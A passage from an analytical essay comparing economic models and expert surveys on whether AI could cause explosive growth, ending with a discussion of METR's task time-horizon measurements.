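With Acemoglu's numbers, the choice of method makes little difference to the result, so critics would have a stronger case against his four inputs than against the theorem. In the hypothetical case, by contrast, the result depends almost entirely on how easily cheap tasks can replace expensive ones, which the formula does not account for.

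The formula also limits the gain from AI, however capable AI becomes. If AI could do every task in the economy and labor cost nothing, the first three inputs would all be 100%, and the result would be a gain of 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. The gain can't be higher because the formula counts only savings on today's tasks. It leaves out new products and faster research, and with them the self-reinforcing growth that other economists model. The estimate of 0.07 points is therefore no evidence against explosive growth, though it is reasonable for what the chatbots of 2023 would do if they barely improved.

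### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The main estimates have changed little. Acemoglu's paper appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025 with the same method. In a later op-ed, Aghion and Bunel repeated their 2024 range of 0.8 to 1.3 points. The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues updated their adoption forecasts and by spring 2025, in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, put the US gain at 0.3 to 0.7 points of total factor productivity, slightly above their earlier range. Arnon warned from the start that new data could change the Penn Wharton projections significantly.

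Other economists consider larger effects than CBO's 0.1 points. Dynan and colleagues examine what an extra 0.5 or 1 point a year would do to the federal budget, though they decline to say how likely either is. Columbia Gorge News reported that one of them, former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf, would now "put in a bigger boost from artificial intelligence" than CBO does. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said US labor productivity growth would probably rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. He rejected the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley expect.

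CBO director Phillip Swagel said in October 2026 that the agency's forecasts due in early 2027 would take account of AI and show stronger growth (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). He also said that stabilizing the federal debt through growth alone would take real growth of 5% to 6% a year, which he called probably not plausible even with AI.

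## Economic models in which growth can explode

The modest estimates are based on cost savings. The standard theory of long-run growth also includes new ideas and new machines, which both depend on output because a richer economy can pay for more research and build more equipment. But economic growth doesn't automatically produce more people. If AI could do people's work, firms could use the proceeds of growth to buy more labor, and the same equations would describe an economy much like the one in *AI 2027*.

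### When machines do the research

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, use a standard equation for how research produces ideas. It has the same form as the equation for software progress in the AI Futures Model, but it covers the technology of the whole economy:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, and if it is 0.5, doubling them raises the pace by about 40%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

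While people do the research, growth stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. The review takes its estimate of λ/β, about one third, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, the number of researchers must grow 3% a year to keep technology growing 1% a year.

Now suppose machines do all the research. Let output be A × K^α, where K is the stock of machines and α is their share in production, with the number of workers fixed. If the economy invests a constant share of its output, K grows in proportion to output, so K is proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). Research grows with K too, which gives:

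growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/(1 − α) − β)

If the exponent is positive, every advance in technology makes the next one come faster. Rearranging gives the condition for explosive growth:

α + λ/β > 1

The table uses the estimate of one third for λ/β and assumes in every row that machines do all the research.

| Machines' share in production (α) | What it could describe | α + λ/β | Growth with a fixed population |
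|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Extra machines add nothing to production | 0.33 | Slows down |
| 0.4 | Roughly today's economy | 0.73 | Slows down |
| 0.67 | Machines do two-thirds of the work | 1 | Stays steady |
| 0.95 | Machines do everything, but land is scarce | 1.28 | Accelerates without limit |

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive the same condition. They use 0.32 for λ/β, so their threshold for α is 0.68. Above the threshold, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before, and output in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time. Real output cannot be infinite, so some limit missing from the equation, such as energy, would eventually constrain growth, which could be extremely fast before then.

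On these numbers, automating research alone isn't enough for growth to explode. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why λ/β might be higher for AI. One is that average ability may have fallen as the research profession expanded, whereas a company can run many copies of its best model. One estimate that corrects for such a decline puts λ/β at three-fifths, which would bring today's economy close to the threshold. For semiconductors, the figure may be as high as 5. The feedback within AI research might therefore be much stronger than in the economy as a whole.

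A long burst of progress is possible even below the threshold. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is about the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months.

Some growth theories predict a smaller effect from automating research. Research may depend on experiments that must be done one after another, or on information that comes only from real economic activity, such as running a factory. Companies may also lose interest in funding inventions if a rival can make each one obsolete within weeks. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone could have a moderate to explosive effect on growth.

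### When machines build machines

Automating production has a more predictable effect. If machines can do all the work needed to make more machines, their number can grow as fast as the economy can invest, even if technology stands still. Erdil and Besiroglu use a rough guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which means the hardware to match one worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, their equations give growth above 30% a year if the economy saves at least 20% of its income, as Western countries have at times done. The $15,000 covers only computing, so AI that did physical work would also need robots.

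Scarce land and raw materials slow this process down less than one might expect. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land, the economy's steady growth rate equals the rate at which technology improves divided by the share of income that doesn't go to machines. If technology improves 1% a year and machines earn a third of income, the economy grows 1.5% a year. If machines earn 95% and landowners the rest, the economy grows 20% a year. That is about ten times the recent US rate but below the 30% a year that Erdil and Besiroglu count as explosive, and growth doesn't accelerate toward infinity.

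Trammell and Korinek give no date or probability for any of this, but they argue that if machines able to do all human work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by 2100 at about even. They measure the 30% growth against the highest output the world has ever had, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't count.

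Karger and colleagues describe these as the odds of explosive growth if AI can broadly replace labor. But the original wording covers both the arrival of such AI and the growth that follows. If the two together have a 50% chance, explosive growth must be more likely than that once such AI exists. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments and take regulation especially seriously, though they note that it would have to hold worldwide for a long time.

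### Weak links

The equations so far assume that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Many tasks don't work like that. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses and no extra nurses can't treat many more patients. Economists call the slow task a weak link, and they describe how well tasks can replace each other with an elasticity of substitution, σ. With two equally weighted tasks, the constant-elasticity production function is:

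Y = [½ × Y₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × Y₂^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task. When σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, and the function simplifies to:

Y = 1 / (½/Y₁ + ½/Y₂)

One unit of each task gives an output of 1. If AI makes the first task, which is half the economy, infinitely productive, ½/Y₁ falls to zero. The second task hasn't changed, so output only doubles, to 1/½ = 2.

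This example leaves the displaced workers idle. If people did both tasks and everyone from the first moved to the second without losing any skill, Y₂ would double and output would reach 4, which is much higher but still finite.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a general formula for other cases. If tasks that make up a share s of spending become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

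| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work, a third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all tasks | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Perfect AI programmers would barely affect GDP directly, whichever elasticity is right. The elasticity matters enormously for broader automation, and at σ = 1 every entry in the table would be infinite. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers weak links the main reason the two groups expect such different growth.

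Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still choose which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of steps like this that people still do.

### From 2.5% growth to infinite income

Jones and Tonetti combine weak links and the idea feedback in one model. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They set σ at 0.3 and estimate the other parameters from US history. They find that since 1950, machines across private business have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points.

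With the first gap, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. With the second gap, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

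Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ, which combines how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much ideas improve machines, and the machines' share of income. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 in the business run and 2.06 in the computer run. At 0.95, growth rises toward 19% a year but takes far more than a century to get there.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can do every task, growth eventually explodes even in the business run.

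The 2060 date shouldn't be read as a forecast. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it diverged from reality before AI had much effect. But in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that Jones's scenarios are too slow, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

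### Models that start from AI

*GATE* (2025) derives the pace of automation from computing power, whereas Jones and Tonetti derive it from history. The simulation, built by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has three linked parts. In the first, investment buys chips and funds research on hardware and software, each of which follows an idea equation like the one above. Together, the chips and research determine the supply of effective compute.

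The second part converts effective compute into automation. Larger training runs widen the range of tasks that AI can do, and the computing power left for running the models determines how many digital workers are available. Companies can partly replace training with more computation per task. In one example, using 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect as a training run ten times as large. The third part calculates output, some of which goes back into chips and research.

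*GATE* allows for weak links, supply-chain delays and physical limits on computing. But it assumes a planner who invests to maximize consumers' long-run welfare and, in the basic version, knows the future. Real investors don't know whether a trillion-dollar data center will pay off, so an optional setting adds that uncertainty, which may slow investment. The model leaves out shortages of training data and any technical progress unrelated to AI. Trammell and Korinek list it among the models that predict near-complete automation of research within several years and rapid growth afterward, though they call parts of these models speculative. Users can change how much effective compute full automation requires, which changes the predicted date.

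*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the Anthropic Institute study whose mildest and most extreme scenarios appeared at the start. It assumes, rather than predicts, what AI can do by 2030 and how widely people use it, then calculates the economic effects.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
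| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, and almost none of that growth comes from the idea feedback. By 2030, AI has raised the stock of ideas by 0.6%. Growth is fast because AI takes over 30% of all human work within a few years and companies add equipment to match. Most of that growth is a one-time gain in the level of output that happens over a short period. Korinek and colleagues say their model can't produce a singularity, partly because research in it still depends on physical tasks and partly because new ideas don't make AI better.

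The model treats self-improving AI as an assumption. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, says the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI and fast adoption. The model leaves out advanced robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss double-digit growth in the next decade. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, stressed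 that even very capable AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

### Which dates come out, and why

| Model | Date | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek | None | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of automation and explosive growth by 2100 | Judgment about AI, regulation and bottlenecks |
| *GATE* | Depends on the user's settings | Effective compute needed for full automation, and investment |
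| Jones and Tonetti, business run | No explosion this century | Slow improvement of machines, and weak links |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer run | Infinite income shortly before 2060 | Fast improvement of machines, and whether any task always needs people |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15.4% growth in 2030 | Assumed ability and adoption of AI |

These models describe what would follow from a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the growth they predict depends on how soon it can also do other kinds of work. None of them independently confirms the 2027 date for such a system.

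In a formula from Jones and Tonetti, income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1) × g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With g at 4.2% and Φ at 2.06, that is about 23 years. Lowering Φ to 1.5 gives 48 years, and lowering it to 1.1 gives 238. If Φ is 1 or less, income never becomes infinite. The formula is only approximate, and the full simulation gives about 40 years, but small errors in Φ can move the date by decades or centuries.

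### Assumptions that are hard to measure

These results depend on numbers that nobody can yet measure. Korinek and colleagues note that estimates of the elasticity between tasks range from below 1 to above 1, the level at which weak links stop limiting output. Bloom's estimate of λ/β doesn't give λ or β separately, so we can't use it to tell whether research would gain much from millions of extra AI workers. Any figure for the share of tasks that machines will never do is a guess.

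Even the historical data are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". The distinction between slow growth and an explosion depends on the 3.6-point gap between machines and people in private business, but that gap shrinks to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the main conclusion doesn't depend on exact values. If AI can replace people in nearly all work, explosive growth follows in models with and without increasing returns, even if investment takes years to have an effect. They accept that predicting such growth means using the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

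Their reply is a good answer to anyone who says economics rules out explosive growth. It is a weaker reason to expect such growth, because the models that agree are partly the work of the same people. Korinek co-wrote both the theoretical review and Anthropic's scenarios, Jones worked on both the weak-links model and Anthropic's scenarios, and Erdil and Besiroglu helped build *GATE*. The reply also applies only once AI can do nearly all work, and whether that will happen is the most disputed point.

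Economic data so far show no sign of an explosion. According to Trammell and Korinek, growth isn't rising, and most production still needs workers alongside machines. They say that if research is automated first, there might be almost no warning in economic statistics. The theory is therefore hard to test in advance. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the business sector, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always do 3% of tasks.

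## When economists and AI experts answer the same questions

Two people whose growth forecasts differ by a factor of ten could disagree about what AI will be able to do, how it would affect the economy, or both. The arrival of more capable AI could settle the first disagreement but not the second, which would require economic data.

### Cunningham's case that the dispute is about AI

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Cunningham collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to the 30% that *GATE* produces with its default settings. Cunningham also charted such forecasts in two groups, "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists", and the insiders expect far more growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the extremes at nearly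 a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's explanation that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, the two groups would forecast similar growth if they agreed on how fast AI will improve. They don't differ much about AI's economic effect today, how quickly firms adopt new technology, or how well AI can substitute for human labor.

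Some of the forecasts in the collection fit this explanation well. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI would add about 1.5 points a year to US productivity growth, assuming that AI handles office tasks of moderate difficulty and that there are no robots. A 2024 model by Korinek and Suh gives growth of about 18% a year, with wages falling by about 85%, when machines learn to do every task within 20 years. The same model gives business as usual if the only change is to assume that some tasks always stay too complex for machines.

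Other pairs of forecasts would differ widely even if the forecasters agreed about AI. *GATE* predicts that the world economy will be growing 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks. In Acemoglu's formula, automating 40% of the economy over a decade and cutting the labor cost of those tasks to zero would raise productivity by only about 2% a year. Unlike Acemoglu's formula, *GATE* lets the economy reinvest its gains in more chips and research.

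The highest and lowest figures also make people's views look further apart than they are. Some of the 14 figures measure productivity and others total growth, and a model's output isn't always its author's forecast. Ege Erdil, *GATE*'s lead author, says he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Comparing forecasts from different models can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about economics, because each model's author made assumptions about both. Karger and colleagues asked the same people about each separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

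Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 and estimated the chance that a panel of experts would pick each as the best match.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Largely automated labs that improve solar cells quickly | Years of research in months or even days |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of one-day jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
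| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept | Prize-caliber novels, plus the film script and the contracts |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

An ability counts only if the AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than that professional's pay for the same time. It counts even if nobody uses it. Respondents then forecast the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn.

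| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of moderate or rapid progress | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Yearly growth 2025–2029, overall forecast | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
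| Share of adults in the labor force in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth in 2050, if progress is rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Economists and AI experts gave almost the same chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. They disagreed more about the effect of rapid progress on economic growth, which AI experts expected to be almost two percentage points higher in the late 2040s than economists did. Economists' median growth forecast for those years was 2.5% overall and 3.5% assuming rapid progress, so even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would typically still be far below a forecast of 30%.

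The economists expected rapid AI progress to do some harm. In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work. The economists expected an aging population and other trends to lower that share to about 59% by 2050 with slow AI progress, and to 55% with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for roughly 10 million of the missing workers in the rapid case. The unemployment rate would still be only 6%, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The richest tenth of households last held 80% of US wealth in 1939, according to the Karger study's summary.

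In their written explanations, economists most often said that productivity gains lag decades behind a new technology. They also expected trade wars, lower immigration and shortages of power and chips to slow growth, and several noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. They were much less certain about the rapid scenario, in which the median economist gave an 80% chance that growth in the late 2040s would fall between 1% and 7%.

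### Splitting the disagreement in two

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by working out how much of the spread in the forecasts comes from each source. They measured the spread as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If Y is growth, R is whether progress turns out to be rapid, and I is the forecaster, the variance splits into four parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

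Here E is an average, and a vertical bar means "given". The table lists the parts in the same order. The "Example" column uses two imaginary forecasters from the study. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't.

| What the part measures | Example | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 |
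|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's doubt about growth in a known scenario | 8% | 79% | 75% |
| Disagreement about growth in the same scenario (economic effects) | 3% | 16% | 19% |
| Each forecaster's doubt about which scenario will happen | 78% | 5% | 5% |
| Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress (AI ability) | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth, even in a known scenario, rather than from disagreement among them. About 98% of the disagreement concerns economic effects. Karger and colleagues, who found the same pattern among the AI experts and also for employment, inequality and household income, concluded that Cunningham was wrong.

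The part for AI ability has a simple form:

disagreement about ability = (growth if rapid − growth if not)² × variance of the forecasters' probabilities

In the example, average growth is 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.24% if it isn't. These averages give more weight to whoever thinks the scenario is more likely. The gap is 5.36 points, and its square is 28.7. The two probabilities, 0.4 and 0.1, have a variance of 0.0225. Multiplying 28.7 by 0.0225 gives 0.65, which is 11% of the total variance of 6.05.

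The growth gap for the real economists is only about one point, so its square is about 1 instead of 29. If half of them had been certain of rapid progress and half certain it wouldn't happen, with the same growth gap, disagreement about AI ability would still have made up only about 10% of the variance, less than disagreement about economic effects. The economists' belief that even rapid progress would add little to growth therefore almost guaranteed the result.

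This doesn't make the calculation wrong, because if forecasters think AI hardly affects growth, their disagreements about AI can't explain much of the difference between their growth forecasts. But the economists do disagree about AI, even though the number in the last row is small. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario chances ranging from 17% to 60%.

The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of them is likelier counts as disagreement about economic effects. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. Because that gap is small, I estimate roughly that correcting this would move only one or two percent of the variance from economic effects to AI ability.

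Karger and colleagues' limit on extreme answers could matter more. They cut off each growth distribution at 10% a year so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate. Some AI experts forecast growth well above that, so the cutoff reduces the disagreement Cunningham was trying to explain.

### What the rapid scenario leaves out

The rapid scenario is more demanding than many people's idea of AGI, since it includes skilled robots, but it stops short of superintelligence. Its AI writes novels as good as prizewinning human ones and runs a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. The description doesn't mention AI that improves itself, and it sets no upper limit on capability. One respondent could therefore imagine AI barely past the moderate scenario while another imagined AI far more capable than that. If they then gave different growth forecasts, the calculation would count the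 difference as a disagreement about economics.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think its effect was small. Most respondents whose written answers departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

Even taken literally, the description might lead a reader to expect more growth than the economists forecast. Doing years of research in days is close to what the explosive-growth models assume. The economists' answers make more sense if they believe in weak links, as Jones and Tonetti do, and think physical work and slow institutions would prevent most of the gain.

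Another difficulty is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the "2030" growth forecast stops at the end of 2029. A respondent could expect an enormous boom from January 2030 onward and still truthfully answer 2.5%. The low forecasts for 2030 are therefore weak evidence of how AI as capable as the rapid scenario describes would affect growth.

The later question, about 2045 to 2049, gives AI plenty of time to affect the economy but doesn't specify how AI develops after 2030. Two people might each give rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance. One expects machines to do nearly all work by 2035, whether progress up to 2030 is moderate or rapid, and forecasts 30% growth in both cases. The other expects AI to stop improving in 2031 and forecasts 2.5% growth in both cases. They disagree only about AI after 2030, but the calculation would attribute their entire disagreement to economic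 effects.

Bayesian Investor, a blogger and superforecaster who took the survey and wrote the critique *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), held views much like the first person's. The blogger no longer had the answers from that survey, but in a similar one in February 2026 had given rapid progress a 49% chance, moderate progress 48% and slow progress 3%, and had forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. The long-run forecast was nearly the same under moderate and rapid progress, because Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labor during the 2030s either way.

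A forecast of growth over a single five-year period can also miss an earlier boom. Bayesian Investor quotes an economist who thought growth might be fast from 2040 to 2045, while firms were adopting AI, and then fall as opportunities ran out. That economist could expect a much richer country in 2050 and still give a low growth rate for the five years to 2050. A question about the size of the economy in 2050 would have captured the earlier growth.

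Bayesian Investor objects more broadly that AI's ability and its adoption aren't separate questions over periods longer than about ten years. Most forecasts of slow adoption are based on existing companies learning to use a new tool. If AI could do nearly every job in a company, entrepreneurs could start firms staffed mostly by AI and put the slow adopters out of business. Someone who doubts that firms will adopt AI quickly may therefore actually doubt that it will ever be that capable. For the years before 2030, though, Bayesian Investor thinks it plausible that the dispute is mostly about the speed of adoption, as Karger and colleagues found.

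### Who answered

Cunningham's claim is about people inside AI companies, and few of them took part. Bayesian Investor points out that only 30 of about 2,200 invited AI industry professionals completed the survey, and suspects that those who saw the least impact from AI had the most time to complete it. Karger and colleagues say their sample only partly captures the views of the industry's most prominent voices. They also suspect that the survey's charts of past growth drew people toward familiar numbers.

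The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides a partial check, because it asked a shorter version of the same questions in February and early March 2026. Its 126 AI experts gave a median of 6% growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, which is not far above the 5.3% in the smaller original survey and still far below 30%. But in both surveys, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10% in that scenario, while three-quarters of the economists on the panel expected less than 6%.

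The forecasts of the panel's economists are also evidence against Cunningham's view. They gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice that given by the economists in the original survey, yet both groups forecast overall growth of 2.5% up to 2030. For the late 2040s, the panel's economists forecast 3.0%, half a percentage point more than the original group. The two surveys asked mostly different people, so they don't show anyone changing their mind, but they suggest that an economist can become much more optimistic about AI without becoming much more optimistic about growth.

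Cunningham could be right about one group of people and Karger and colleagues about another. Economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects, both with each other and with the typical AI expert who answered the survey. Their disagreement with people who expect explosive growth is probably also about how far AI will advance, because many of those people have in mind AI that keeps improving well beyond the rapid scenario. The survey never asked the economists what they would forecast in that case.

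Some economists reject the industry's view of AI itself. In an October 2026 exchange reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu suggested that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". He accepts that the models are impressive but thinks people mistake autonomous pursuit of goals for intelligence, which he considers more general and better suited to its surroundings.

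Others raise objections that would hold even if AI improved. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle complains that nearly all studies estimate how much more people could produce with AI, and few consider what the extra output would be for. An economy grows by meeting people's needs and wants, so higher productivity alone doesn't guarantee growth. Bayesian Investor considers the similar idea that economists may imagine a future in which people already have nearly everything they want, but sees no reason to treat it as the default.

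### Why argument changes so few minds

According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the camps stay far apart even after comparing their reasons, and even when they have an incentive to find common ground. The article's author, who is skeptical about sudden change, admits that skeptics have been no better at persuading their opponents than their opponents have been at persuading them. The article suggests that the disagreement may come more from the beliefs people start with than from what they believe about AI.

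Bayes' rule explains how such a difference can survive an honest exchange of evidence:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence for a claim is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one person starts with a 50% chance that AI will cause explosive growth and another starts with 2%. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming. The first person's estimate rises to 75% and the second's to only about 6%. Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 48 to about 69 percentage points. To bring the second person from 2% to 50%, the evidence would have to be 49 times as likely if explosive growth is coming.

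People's starting beliefs depend largely on which history they think is relevant. An economist who starts from the past 150 years of steady growth will want extraordinary support for a forecast of 30%. Bayesian Investor looks much further back, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson that treats all of human history as a series of growth phases, each much faster than the last. Someone who starts there should expect another acceleration and would find steady growth until 2050 surprising. Both histories are accurate, but neither includes a machine that can do everything a worker can.

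Starting beliefs can't fully explain the disagreement, because strong enough evidence would eventually outweigh them. But the evidence so far is mostly about what AI can do, while much of the economists' doubt is about how that will affect the economy. An impressive new model might persuade an economist to give the rapid scenario a 50% chance instead of 14%. At the median forecasts for the late 2040s, that would add only about a third of a percentage point to expected growth. A sustained rise in productivity in industries that had adopted AI would address the economists' doubt much more directly. That evidence may not come soon, even if the optimists are right. Bayesian Investor's median forecast is that AI's effects on the whole economy will start to become obvious in early 2030.

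## Can the length of tasks AI completes be extrapolated to a date?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI can do, and much of the case for expecting automated AI research in the 2020s rests on how fast it has grown. Extrapolating it to a date requires choosing a starting horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time, and these choices can move the date by years.

### How METR measures time horizons

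METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks, giving them the same instructions as the AI. They had up to eight hours and earned bonuses for speed or success, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task.

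Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that b is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 has a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

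A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works. AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the project, and an employee who knows the code might need much less.

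METR's original study, from March 2025, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was roughly 110 days, and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

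Some of the acceleration comes from a change in the test. When METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 in January, estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper.

### A firmer slope than level

The latest horizon estimates are very imprecise, because only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

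In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that the test tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged that the model was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

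A few hard tasks can also distort the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

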